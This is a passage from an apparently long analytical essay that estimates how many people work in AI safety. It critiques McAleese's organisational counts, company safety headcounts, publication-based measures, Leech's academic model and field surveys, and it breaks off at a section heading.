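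McAleese's estimate of the staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI fell from 25 in 2022 to 10 in 2025, but most of the fall may come from a change in who was counted. In 2022 the centre's website listed 40 people: 8 researchers, 21 graduate students and 11 interns. McAleese treated students and interns as full-time researchers but reduced the total to 25 because he doubted that everyone was there full time. A researcher at the centre, commenting on the EA Forum copy of *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, called the 2025 figure a major undercount and estimated 18 technical FTEs.

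The Leverhulme Centre's count, by contrast, is too high. A researcher there said that the 25 FTEs covered a very broad range of work on AI governance, ethics and the humanities, of which perhaps a quarter concerned the risks of very advanced AI. That would be about 6 people, close to the 4 that McAleese counted in 2022 after Mauricio's objections. The researcher expected a similar problem at other broad institutes, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. McAleese replied that each non-technical figure already included a guess at the fraction of staff who focused on safety, admitted that some guesses might be too high, and offered to lower the Leverhulme Centre's. Cutting the Leverhulme Centre, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute to a quarter each would remove about 41 FTEs, or 8% of the printed non-technical total.

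The researcher from the Center for Human-Compatible AI noticed that the technical list omitted many Chinese groups, including some that explicitly call their work AI safety. The only technical row that names a Chinese institution is Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University, with 10 FTEs. The researcher also suggested looking at American university centres for "responsible AI", depending on the definition of safety, and asked McAleese to publish the rules for inclusion. McAleese said the list covered organisations that focus on, or contribute significantly to, work on the safety of human-level AI, including its governance. This definition is looser than the 2022 one, which covered only work to reduce existential risk. Other readers thought the company figures were too low, and McAleese agreed that they might be.

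The researcher's main objection was that the count measures "the number of people working at AI safety organizations", so it misses academics and others who work on safety under another label, some of them almost full time. The researcher expected these omissions to outweigh any overcounting at the listed organisations. McAleese fully agreed and described the count as a proxy for the size of the field.

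The academics left out of the count probably have fewer EA ties than the people in it, so the omission affects any estimate of effective altruists' share of the field. In 2024 McAleese suspected that safety work in academia had grown faster than staff at new EA organisations. If so, dividing the number of effective altruists in the field by 1,100 would give too high a share, and the error would be growing.

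### How fast the field grew

McAleese's count for technical work doubled from 300 in 2022 to 600 in 2025. The cube root of 2 is 1.26, so this is compound growth of 26% a year over the three years. McAleese also published growth rates from curves fitted to each year from 2010 to 2025.

| Yearly growth | Technical | Non-technical | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the rounded totals, 2022 to 2025 | 26% | 71% | 40% |
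| From the unrounded totals, 2022 to 2025 | 30% | 80% | 45% |
| McAleese's fitted rate, 2010 to 2025 | 21% | About 30% | Not given |

Rounding accounts for four or five points of the technical and combined rates, and for nine points of the non-technical rate. Wider coverage has a larger effect, which can be roughly estimated by sorting the rows of the 2025 tables by whether the organisation appeared in the corresponding 2022 table and by when it opened.

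| Where the 2025 FTEs are | Technical | Non-technical |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations also named in 2022 | 223 (197 in 2022) | 166 (76 in 2022) |
| Organisations that existed by 2022 but were not in that table | 143 | 128 |
| Organisations founded in 2023 or later | 238 | 195 |
| Total | 604 | 489 |

The technical groups named in both years grew only from 197 to 223 FTEs, or 4% a year. Anthropic and Apart Research together gained 51 FTEs, but 28 were lost when two groups closed and MIRI stopped its technical research. The rest stayed almost level. Most of the growth came from new organisations, which had 238 FTEs by 2025.

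The 2025 count includes 143 technical FTEs at organisations that existed in 2022 but were missing from the first list. Of these, 20 are at the Stanford Center for AI Safety, which dates from 2018, and 12 are in David Bau's interpretability group, which dates from 2022. Omitting these organisations from the first list makes the field look smaller in 2022 than it was, and its later growth look faster. Nobody recorded how many people they had in 2022, so any correction needs an assumption about how organisations grow, and McAleese has used two different ones.

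### Two ways of filling in the past

McAleese knows each organisation's founding year and how many staff it had at the time of the count, but not how many it had in between. For the 2022 model, he assumed that staff numbers had grown linearly from zero at the founding. For the 2025 model, he assumed that every organisation had had its current number of staff since its founding.

Google DeepMind opened in 2010 and has 30 technical FTEs in the 2025 table. The straight-line assumption gives it no safety researchers in 2010, 10 in 2015 and 20 in 2020, while the constant assumption gives it 30 in its first year. The two assumptions produce very different histories when applied to every row of the corrected technical table.

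| Year | Constant since founding | Straight line from zero |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 56 | 22 |
| 2016 | 108 | 26 |
| 2022 | 386 | 132 |
| 2025 | 604 | 604 |
| Yearly growth, 2022 to 2025 | 16% | 66% |

A LessWrong reader who remembered the field in 2015 thought McAleese's figure for that year was too high, and guessed that at most 30 people were then researching existential risk from AI. McAleese agreed, and attributed the error to the assumption that each organisation's staff numbers had stayed constant. The estimate of 22, which assumes straight-line growth, fits the reader's guess much better. The straight-line method is less accurate for recent years because it assigns no staff in 2022 to organisations founded that year, although McAleese's 2022 table listed 10 researchers each for Conjecture and two other new groups. McAleese also noted that a straight line is a poor fit for organisations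 that grow quickly and then level off.

Because the model assumes each organisation's headcount is constant, the modelled field grows only when somebody founds an organisation. Anthropic's rise from 15 to 40 FTEs adds nothing to growth after 2021, because the model counts 40 from the start. This inflates the early years and flattens the curve, so the fitted 21% growth rate is probably too low for the whole period.

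The two assumptions allow a rough correction for coverage. The older organisations missing from the technical table would have had 37 FTEs in 2022 if their staff grew in a straight line, or 143 if it stayed constant. Adding these to the 197 at named groups gives a 2022 total of 234 to 340, excluding independents, whom the 2025 table also mostly lacks. Growth to 604 in 2025 is then between 21% and 37% a year. The same correction for non-technical work gives 34% to 56%, well below the 71% implied by the headline totals. Technical and non-technical work combined grew by 26% to 44% a year on the same basis.

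Even the corrected non-technical rate is probably too high, because McAleese also counted more generously in 2025 at some organisations that appear in both tables. His count for the Leverhulme Centre rose from 4 FTEs to 25, but an estimate from a researcher there would put the increase at about 2.

The fitted growth rate of about 30% a year for non-technical work shows very little about how fast governance work has grown recently. McAleese found that a straight line fitted this side of the field well, but linear growth adds the same number of people each year, so the percentage growth keeps falling and a single rate can only be an average. The published figure matches the compound rate from 10 FTEs in 2010 to 500 in 2025, and also the rate from one organisation to 49. Both starting points come from a single row, for DeepMind, which is counted as having 10 governance staff in the year it opened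 because its headcount is assumed to be constant.

One reader thought the technical curves were beginning to flatten into an S shape. McAleese replied that it was only September, so the list did not yet include all of 2025's new organisations. That explains part of the slowdown, but not the drop from 2023 to 2024. At the time of the count, organisations founded in 2023 had 136 FTEs, those founded in 2024 had 83, and those founded in 2025 had 24. Most of the gap between 2023 and 2024 comes from one government body, the UK AI Security Institute, which had 50 FTEs. Young organisations are also usually small and hard to find, so the flattening could easily be an effect of the method.

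### Forecasts and outside checks

The 2022 model estimated that the number of technical researchers was growing by 28% a year and predicted 484 for 2025. McAleese counted 620, or 604 after the correction, so the forecast was about a fifth too low. Most of the gap came from the model's starting figure rather than from faster growth. McAleese had fitted the curve to an older list of 237 researchers, and did not refit it when readers' comments helped raise the total to 277. Growth of 28% a year from 277 would have given 581, only 4% below the corrected count. This close match does not show that 28% was right, because part of the 2025 count comes from organisations that the first list had missed.

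The forecast for organisations was more clearly wrong. McAleese expected the number of technical organisations to grow from about 20 to 40 by 2029, but had already listed more than 60 by 2025. At least 20 of these had existed in 2022, so better searching accounts for much of the difference. McAleese also predicted 1,000 technical researchers by 2028 in one part of the 2022 post and by 2030 in another. Even at the fitted growth rate of 21%, the 2025 figure would pass 1,000 during 2028.

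*AI safety undervalues founders* gives a growth rate of 25% a year for "deployed research talent". This is within the corrected range for technical safety work, 21% to 37% a year, but it only weakly confirms that range, because the article links to McAleese's count, Kidd had supplied some of the data for that count, and the article does not explain how Kidd calculated the 25%. Kidd contrasts this rate with the leading AI companies, which grew two- or threefold a year. A commenter on LessWrong estimated slower growth, of 30% to 40% a year, in the number of people working to make AI more capable. Since that estimate overlaps with the range for technical safety work, McAleese's data are not precise enough to show whether safety work is falling behind on that measure.

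### How many people the 2025 count missed

Another LessWrong reader tried to estimate the undercount from McAleese's revisions. McAleese's 2022 estimate of the number of technical researchers in 2016 was under 50, but the figure was over 100 in the 2025 model. If each new count includes people who had already been working on safety for years, the present count must be missing people too. The reader calculated that the true total might be 50% to 100% higher, which would be roughly 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs.

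McAleese attributed the revision to a longer list of organisations and a changed assumption about past staff. The changed assumption alone is enough to explain the 2016 figure. Under the old straight-line assumption, the longer list gives only 26 FTEs for 2016, well under 50. The reader has therefore mistaken a change in the model for newly discovered people.

The reader was still probably right that the count is too low. The 2022 technical table missed organisations with 37 to 143 FTEs in total, equal to 19% to 73% of the staff at the organisations it named, though the "Other" row may have included a few of them. If the 2025 search missed a similar proportion, the technical total would be about 720 to 1,040. The 2025 search was more thorough, so the lower end seems more likely.

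McAleese's two lists contain about 110 organisations after removing duplicates, but Kidd mentioned knowing of about 150 that promote AI safety, and a commenter on the EA Forum thought dozens were missing. Forty more organisations with five FTEs each, the median for the technical table, would add 200 people and bring the whole field to about 1,300. So missing safety organisations alone are unlikely to explain the gap between McAleese's 1,100 and the "few thousand" that 80,000 Hours estimates.

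A reader asked for a follow-up in 2026, but by June of that year McAleese had not published one. If the field kept growing at the corrected rate of 26% to 44%, a count made in September 2026 with the same coverage would come to about 1,400 to 1,600 FTEs.

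## Safety staff at the leading AI companies

McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists 40 technical FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, for a total of 85. Some readers thought these figures were too low, and six months later a Bloomberg columnist counted more than four times as many.

Parmy Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, suggested that the people working to make AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight, and called the staffing figures behind the remark "a rough estimate". The figures come second-hand from Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary of the column, which gives about 373 people working full time on safety out of more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%, at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's company xAI. Mentat adds that the counting method is undisclosed and safety roles are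 undefined, so the 373 could include policy staff and content moderators as well as alignment researchers. The 373 deserves less trust than McAleese's table because it is a single total, with no separate rows for readers to dispute.

Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) used this tally of four companies to make a claim about the whole industry. With McAleese's figures for everybody else added, the field would need about four such flights.

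### Fifteen, dozens or two hundred

In May 2026, during the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Zico Kolter said that about 200 people work on safety at the company and listed the teams, according to techyes' live update *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*. Kolter is a Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs OpenAI's safety and security committee. The other three companies do not seem to have given comparable totals.

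Two hundred is 13 times McAleese's figure for the same company. Most of the gap probably comes from the kinds of job included. McAleese looked for teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability, and judged their size partly from research agendas and publications. A count made this way will include OpenAI's alignment team, which works on training models to follow human values. It will include only part of the safety systems team, which runs evaluations and builds guardrails, because people who build guardrails for a product may publish very little. Kolter's list also included the preparedness team, which applies OpenAI's framework for dangerous capabilities, and several teams that carry out investigations. Another team writes the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, and McAleese might have classed that work as governance rather than technical safety.

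Kolter's idea of safety is broad too. In an interview carried by SecurityWeek, Kolter included some problems that resemble ordinary computer security and others that don't, such as whether a model helps people design bioweapons or carry out cyberattacks, and how chatbots affect their users' mental health. McAleese's 2022 definition, which covered only existential risk, would exclude the mental health work. One person may do both kinds of work. Suppose an engineer spends a month building a filter that stops a chatbot from answering questions about nerve agents, then spends the next month retraining it to recognise users who are thinking of suicide. The engineer's job title, team and most of the code stay the same. Under McAleese's definition the engineer would count as half an FTE, but nobody outside the company could know that.

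The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* gives a figure between the two. It reports that xAI's safety team, which worked to prevent major harms such as users building cyberweapons, had two or three people for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had "dozens" on similar teams. If that is right, 15 looks low for OpenAI even under a fairly narrow definition. McAleese can't have meant to exclude all misuse work, since one of the count's research categories covers jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

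The number for xAI depends on what counts as AI safety work. According to the same article, separate safety teams at X, Musk's social media site, repeatedly warned managers that its AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. If that kind of work counts, the number for Musk's companies is higher than two or three.

Reorganisations also make safety staff hard to count. OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team, which had worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, and later its AGI readiness team. Kolter said that other teams were doing some of that research. An outsider who counts by team would drop these researchers when their team closed and might never find them again. But if other teams took on only some of the research, the rest may have been cut, and OpenAI had a reason to present its safety effort generously while defending itself in court.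 The 200 is therefore best read as everyone OpenAI is willing to call safety staff.

A few critics would count nobody at these companies. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers Adler knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". One forum commenter argued that none of the companies does any safety work that could prevent human extinction, and that the world would be slightly safer if they had no safety teams, because it would be easier to lobby to shut the companies down. Whether or not these critics are right about the companies, their view is a poor basis for a workforce count, which records what people are paid to do. If a count included only people whose work succeeds, nobody could know the total until the outcome was clear, and a good part of the nonprofit sector might be excluded too.

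### The share of published research

A company's publications are easier to observe than its staffing. Lennart Finke's *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* (2026) compares OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind by what they publish. Its data are 59 posts on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 on Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers in DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023.

Finke gave the titles to Gemini Flash 3, a Google language model, which estimated how likely each item was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve to each company's results over time, with 90% confidence intervals. Rounding makes the curves easier to fit but loses information. Ten titles that each have a 40% chance of being about safety should include about four safety papers, but rounding counts none of them.

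OpenAI's safety share rose over time and DeepMind's rose slightly. Anthropic's fell, which surprised Finke, whose social circle generally considered Anthropic the most committed to safety, with DeepMind and OpenAI tied for second. Anthropic also came first in McAleese's figures. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation is based mostly on its work from around 2023, and that someone looking only at recent output might rank it equal to OpenAI.

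The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. The companies' confidence intervals overlap, or nearly do. A reader pointed out that Anthropic publishes many safety posts only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke had not searched, and Finke agreed that the analysis needed a second version. If Anthropic moved more of its safety writing to that blog over the years, the missing posts could explain the entire decline. Finke also suggested that Anthropic's safety research may have held steady while the company had more product news to announce.

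Another reader thought that no public data could show how much of the work on the most advanced language models goes into safety, because companies rarely publish research that makes those models more capable. Finke had expected companies to publish successful results after about six months. If the reader is right, safety's share of publications is higher than its share of this work at all three companies. DeepMind also publishes a great deal of scientific research unrelated to its Gemini models, which lowers safety's share of its publications.

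Even a perfect version of this measure would not give a headcount, since some researchers publish far more than others. If a company had 40 safety researchers who published 20 papers a year, and 400 capabilities researchers who were allowed to publish only 20, safety would make up half of its publications but 9% of its researchers. Finke suggested using preprints instead of blog posts and weighting each by its number of authors. This would bring the measure closer to effort but would still miss whatever the companies keep secret. Finke described the original analysis as an accurate measurement of something with a doubtful connection to the thing of interest, which seems fair.

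### Job openings

*What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) analyses the roles that the leading companies were advertising in early March 2026, about two weeks before Olson's column.

| Share of open roles | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and related work, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
| Sales and related work, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
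| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

Denain and Hutcheson did not calculate the share of job openings that were for safety roles. Their figure for research sets a rough upper limit on safety research, since it is part of research. At OpenAI, 21 openings for work on its own chips made up 3% of the total, which implies about 700 openings overall. Research of every kind accounted for 7%, or about 50 openings, compared with nearly 200 in sales. Safety jobs in policy, security or product engineering would be additional, so safety's total share could exceed 7%.

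Reading the advertisements one by one could fill this gap, but it would still reveal little about current staff. Denain and Hutcheson warn that a team with 20 openings may be large and growing or may not exist yet, and that a single listing can lead to ten hires or none.

The postings are more useful for understanding Olson's 3.4%. When a company hires salespeople, safety staff become a smaller share of its employees even if the balance between safety and capabilities research hasn't changed. This affects some companies more than others. DeepMind, for example, barely needs to recruit for sales because Google's sales organisation sells Gemini. Suppose two companies each have 100 safety staff and 900 other researchers and engineers, but one also employs 1,000 salespeople while the other leaves selling to its parent. Safety staff are 5% of the first company and 10% of the second, even though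 their research is identical. Olson compares safety roles with the money spent on making AI more powerful, but safety staff's share of all employees does not measure that balance.

The 3.4% figure is out of date. Soon after the column appeared, OpenAI was reported to be planning for 8,000 employees by the end of 2026, nearly twice as many as it had. Kolter's figure of 200 would be a little under 5% of the company's size in March but only 2.5% of 8,000. Nolan reports that Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees by November. If OpenAI keeps to its plan, the two companies will have at least 13,000 employees, more than the roughly 11,000 that all four companies had in March. They would need about 440 safety staff between them to keep the share at 3.4%.

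### What the larger figure does to the total

Replacing McAleese's figure of 85 with 373 raises the technical total by 288 FTEs, from 620 to 908 using the total first published, or from 604 to 892 using the corrected one. Either way, the estimate grows by almost half, and no other single correction to the 2025 table is nearly as large.

But 908 is not a better estimate than 620. The 373 probably includes people in policy, and McAleese's non-technical table already has a row for DeepMind, so adding the two tables together would count some people twice. The figures are also from dates six months apart, and the companies were hiring quickly. The new figure covers four companies and the old one three, though that hardly matters if xAI's team is still as small as it was in 2025. The difference in definition matters most, because the total would combine a broad count for the companies with narrower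 counts for everyone else. Nobody knows what portion of the 373 McAleese would have counted, but the total is easy to work out for any given portion.

| Portion of the 373 that fits McAleese's definition | Company FTEs | Technical total | Companies' share of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 93 | 612 | 15% |
| Half | 187 | 706 | 26% |
| All | 373 | 892 | 42% |

If only about a quarter of the 373 fit, the columnist's and McAleese's estimates match almost exactly. The true portion is probably higher, since The Washington Post reports "dozens" at OpenAI and McAleese acknowledges that the company figures might be too low.

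Kolter's testimony gives a firmer number, 200, for a similar check. Replacing only OpenAI's 15 with it would bring the corrected total to 789 and account for nearly two thirds of the whole increase. If OpenAI's 200 are part of the 373, as Mentat's summary implies, Anthropic and DeepMind have about 170 between them, roughly two and a half times McAleese's 70, whereas OpenAI has 13 times his 15. McAleese could have missed some researchers at all three companies, but such an uneven gap suggests that OpenAI's number is based on a much looser definition.

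The last column of the table affects claims about who works in the field the most, including how many of them are effective altruists. Company staff are about a seventh of the technical workforce in McAleese's table, and about two fifths if all 373 belong in it. The larger total, 892 in March 2026, can't be used to measure growth from McAleese's 277 technical researchers in September 2022. That comparison would imply growth of 40% a year, but the 2022 figure includes only 55 people at these companies, under the stricter definition.

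## University researchers and authors of safety papers

Counts based on organisations leave out most university researchers, because few of them belong to a group with "safety" in its name. Gavin Leech, then a doctoral student, tried to estimate their contribution in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020). He argued that academics in neighbouring fields contribute at least the same order of magnitude as "EA safety", so the field is less neglected than 80,000 Hours and others had claimed.

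Leech defined "EA safety" by organisation rather than by belief. It covers the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI, the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI, and independent researchers. Perhaps a third of this work took place at universities, and Leech put that third on the EA side to avoid counting it twice. A graduate student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI who had never heard of effective altruism would therefore count as part of EA safety, so the comparison is of little use for estimating how many safety workers are effective altruists.

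### Leech's method

Leech collected several overlapping lists for the EA side. Since late 2018, 94 people had posted on the Alignment Forum, 37 of whom Leech knew to be full time. AI Watch listed 778 people, many of them inactive or working on other risks, and an 80,000 Hours discussion group had 400 members, almost all junior. A review of the field's research in 2019 covered about 110 AI researchers who had published that year, most of them effective altruists or close to the movement. The 110 is probably the best figure to compare with academia, since it counts people who were producing research.

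For the academic side, Leech started with a rough estimate of 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI, then guessed four proportions:

- C is the share of AI work that goes into making systems more capable.
- S is the share that goes into short-term safety, meaning the safety of present systems.
- CS is the share of capabilities work that also helps short-term safety.
- SL is the share of short-term safety work that also helps with controlling AGI.

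The share of academic AI work that bears on controlling AGI is then (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL). The first term is capabilities research that happens to help, such as work on robustness, since a system that breaks when its input is noisy is both less useful and less safe. Multiplying the share by the number of academics gives the equivalent number working full-time on controlling AGI.

Leech then cut this number by 80%, assuming that five units of neighbouring academic work are worth one unit of work aimed directly at AGI. The discount makes sense for judging neglectedness, which depends on useful effort, but not for counting workers, because each researcher counts as one regardless of how useful their work is.

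To illustrate the formula with invented proportions, suppose there are 90,000 academics, C is 80%, and S and CS are both 5%. Short-term safety then takes up 4% + 5% = 9% of academic work, the equivalent of 8,100 people, and SL determines how many of them count.

| SL | Relevant share of academic AI work | Full-time equivalents | After the 80% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09% | 81 | 16 |
| 10% | 0.9% | 810 | 162 |
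| 30% | 2.7% | 2,430 | 486 |

The result is proportional to SL, which nobody has measured. At 1%, academia adds little to the 110 researchers on the EA side, and at 30% it outweighs them four to one even after the discount. The two sides are equal when about 0.6% of academic AI work is relevant. That share is small enough to make Leech's main conclusion easy to believe, but too small for anyone to estimate reliably by intuition.

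Hilton had the same problem when adapting the model in 2023. The adapted version gave a 90% range of 125 to 1,848 technical FTEs, including staff at safety organisations. The top of that range is 15 times the bottom, compared with five times for the estimate Hilton based on McAleese's list. The mean was 580 FTEs. Subtracting the 196 to 267 given by Hilton's other two methods leaves roughly 310 to 380 academics, or 0.3% to 0.5% of academia if Hilton kept Leech's figure for its size.

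### The replies to Leech

Most of the critics accepted that academia was large but disputed the discount. One commenter, Buck, thought that alignment needed focused attention and that people trying to do something else would rarely help with its core problems. Buck guessed that EA safety did about 70% of the work, weighted by value. With the 110 EA researchers and 810 relevant academics in the middle row of the table, that would mean a discount of about 94%. Buck also noted that Leech had listed nine notable academic contributions from two decades, and two from EA safety in 2019 alone that seemed more important.

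Another commenter, Vojta, asked how much less useful research is when the researcher has never heard of existential risk from AI. Vojta thought the loss might be only 10% but would not have been too surprised by 98%. At those discounts, the same 810 academics would count as 729 or about 16.

A third objection was that the same argument would imply that other causes are not neglected either. One reader pointed out that universities employ many people who study animals, and that it would be strange to conclude from this that animal welfare is not neglected. Benjamin Todd made a similar point about most of the problems 80,000 Hours works on. If every cause gets help from neighbouring fields, counting that help changes the ranking only if AI safety gets more of it than other causes do.

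A reader who was deploying AI in hospital radiology clinics thought Leech had left out a larger group, the commercial engineers who struggle with robustness every day. Leech agreed that industry mattered more, and eventually concluded that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound." That seems about right, since the model shows that academia could easily supply hundreds of FTEs, but not whether academia actually does.

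### Counting papers

Publication data can replace some of these guesses. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) looked for clusters of related papers on robustness, interpretability and reward learning (teaching a system what people want). According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they found eight, with a little over 15,000 papers, or 0.8% of the more than 1.9 million papers on AI.

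Toner and Acharya wrote for CSET, whose Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) later made a broader count. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* says that the field has no authoritative journal and no accepted rule for what belongs in it, so CSET staff wrote a definition and tested it by labelling articles themselves. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that a trained model found about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, around 2% of all AI research. The number published each year grew by 312% over that period, an average of 33% a year.

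Two per cent of Leech's 84,000 to 103,000 academics would be about 1,700 to 2,100 people, but most of them would not be working on AGI. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* includes algorithmic fairness, gender bias and data poisoning among its themes. Its 2% is therefore closer to Leech's S, the share of work on short-term safety, and estimating the share relevant to catastrophic risk still requires multiplying it by SL, which is unknown.

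Newer counts use language models to classify papers at leading conferences by title and abstract. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Its definition of safety research covered aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and excluded general reliability research. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) applied a similar definition to three machine learning conferences. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling and addiction as AI risks, used a wider definition, under which "information hazards" were the largest topic.

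| Count | Year | Safety papers | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silva | 2020 | 34 | 0.5% |
| *Brainrot* | 2022 | About 600 | 9% |
| Silva | 2023 | 160 | 1.5% |
| Silva | 2025 | 1,282 | 6.4% |
| *Brainrot* | 2025 | Over 2,000 | 12% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | 2026, two conferences | 999 | 8.3% |

The definition affects the growth rate even more than the level. The number of papers rose a little over threefold in the three years to 2025 by the wider definition, and eightfold in two years by Silva's. Some of Silva's increase may come from researchers who had long worked on similar problems and began to describe them in terms of language models and alignment. By both definitions, the number of papers grew much faster than McAleese's estimate of technical FTEs, which doubled between 2022 and 2025.

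Most of this growth came from outside the organisations that McAleese counts. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* also searched the full text of each safety paper for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. It found them in five of the nine papers from 2019, but in only 150 (16%) of the 954 available papers from 2026. The search missed an estimated 10% of affiliations, too few to change the result much. The list also includes Mila, a large academic institute in Montreal, so not all of the 16% is by people with ties to effective altruism.

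### From authors to full-time equivalents

One can estimate the workforce from a count of papers by estimating the number of different authors and multiplying it by the average share of the year they spend on safety. Roytburg and Miller's study of co-authorship found 20,690 authors for 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, or 3.2 per paper. At that ratio, the 1,282 papers from 2025 that Silva counted would have about 4,100 authors.

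There are no data on hours for the second step, but repeat authorship is a rough indicator. Roytburg and Miller classed 9,634 authors as purely safety researchers, and only 1,233 of them (13%) had written two or more of the papers.

| Assumed share of the year spent on safety | FTEs in 2025 |
|---|---|
| A tenth for everyone | 410 |
| Half for the 13% who are repeat authors, a tenth for the rest | 620 |
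| A quarter for everyone | 1,025 |
| Half for everyone | 2,050 |

The 620 FTEs in the second row are close to McAleese's technical total of about 600, but the two figures mostly cover different people. If the tracked organisations and funders account for 16% of the effort, the same as their share of the 2026 papers, about 520 of the 620 FTEs are outside them. Adding these to McAleese's total would nearly double it, though some people would be counted twice because McAleese lists several university groups. The calculation uses invented time shares, so it shows only that McAleese's total could plausibly be missing several hundred academics.

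Authors with a single paper are the largest source of error, because one may be a statistician who helped for a week and another a doctoral student who will work on nothing else for four years. The 13% figure is also probably too low. Roytburg and Miller called authors "pure" only if none of their papers matched an ethics keyword, and a match becomes more likely as people write more papers. Another 2,328 repeat authors fell into the mixed category. Including everyone in that category raises the share of repeat authors to 27% and the estimate from 620 to about 850.

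Keyword searches can also pick up irrelevant papers. Roytburg and Miller's 114 safety terms include "autonomous systems", which could match a paper on warehouse robots, although a language model then checked each match. Silva used a language model from the start because "alignment" can refer to matching up two medical images as well as to aligning AI with human values. A human reviewer sided with Silva's model in 96 of 131 cases where a second model disagreed with it, so the labels are usable but far from exact.

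Leaving out unpublished work lowers the estimate. The three conferences accept only 20% to 30% of submissions, and many safety researchers never submit. In 2023 David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, reported the reasons researchers outside academia gave for this: they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, did not know how to write machine learning papers, or were too busy. Transformer later repeated his account. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) found no peer-reviewed conference devoted to safety alone. To assemble 1,780 safety papers, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had to add preprints from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

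Publication counts tend to miss staff at nonprofits and companies. A proper estimate would need to combine these counts with organisational counts and match names across the two.

Governance researchers write fewer machine learning papers, so McAleese looked at Google Scholar, where academics choose tags for their own profiles. The tag "AI governance" appeared on about 45 profiles in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025, an increase of almost 90% a year. That is faster than McAleese's non-technical FTEs grew, but adding a tag takes a few seconds and people have little reason to remove one. Researchers outside AI safety, such as somebody who studies how hospitals buy software, may also use the tag.

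In 2022 McAleese estimated from the 45 profiles that there were about 10 FTEs outside the listed organisations. At the same ratio, 300 profiles would imply about 67 FTEs. The 2025 table has no row for people outside the listed organisations, so its non-technical total of 500 may be too low by roughly that amount.

### Unlabelled safety work and labelled work on other risks

Academics object that counts based on organisations, or on concern about extinction, leave out people who do safety research under another name. One of them raised this with McAleese about the 2025 count. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 mainly peer-reviewed papers and concluded that AI safety continues a long engineering tradition of making technologies such as aircraft and medicines safe. They argue that defining the field by existential risk excludes researchers who are committed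 to safety for other reasons.

Some of the exclusion may also be social. An expert interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* suspected that the safety community was prejudiced against traditional academia and thought little good research had come from it. Most academics, for their part, had dismissed alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently, Krueger told Transformer.

The opposing complaint is that much research labelled as safety has little to do with catastrophe. The largest group of papers in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review dealt with noise and outliers in data. Silva, who criticises the field for neglecting harm to Black communities, found that only 28 of 2,182 safety papers (1%) were mainly about control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* found 101 of 2,328 (4%) on the same four topics.

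Even 4% underestimates the share of papers relevant to catastrophic risk. Each paper had only one main topic, and interpretability, the largest topic in both counts, is central to many plans for controlling advanced AI. But not all interpretability research serves that purpose. One of Leech's readers believed that over 90% of work on explaining AI decisions showed almost nothing about how models work inside. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* does not score papers for relevance to existential risk, because language models judged this poorly and people sometimes disagreed with each other.

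The closest thing to a survey of the academics themselves is Field's (2025) survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine learning papers, and 111 replied. More than three quarters agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet 63% of the academics had at most heard of scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI on tasks that people struggle to check. Similarly, 70% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with different goals will tend to seek the same things, such as self-preservation.

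Both ideas are standard in the safety courses and forums linked to effective altruism, so these academics probably did not come through those courses or forums. However, few of them were safety researchers, and the response rate was 10%, so the people who replied may have been unusually interested in the subject. The survey makes it plausible that many academics would take up safety work without any contact with the movement, but it doesn't count those who have.

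The choice between the two positions directly affects estimates of effective altruists' share of the field. Suppose two researchers publish equally good defences against jailbreaks. One is an effective altruist who fears extinction, and the other wants to stop a bank's chatbot from leaking account details. Counting by the content of the research includes both and gives an effective-altruist share of 50%, while counting by motive includes only the first and gives 100%.

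## Two surveys of people in the field: Open Philanthropy 2020 and AE Studio 2024

Surveys can show what people in the field believe and how they came to the work, which counts of organisations and papers can't. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) surveyed people in and around the field in 2020, and AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research of its own, did so in 2024. Open Philanthropy asked about effective altruism in great detail, but it mostly invited people its staff or advisers already knew. AE Studio's survey was open to any alignment researcher, but apparently had no question about whether respondents were effective altruists.

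### Open Philanthropy's invitation list

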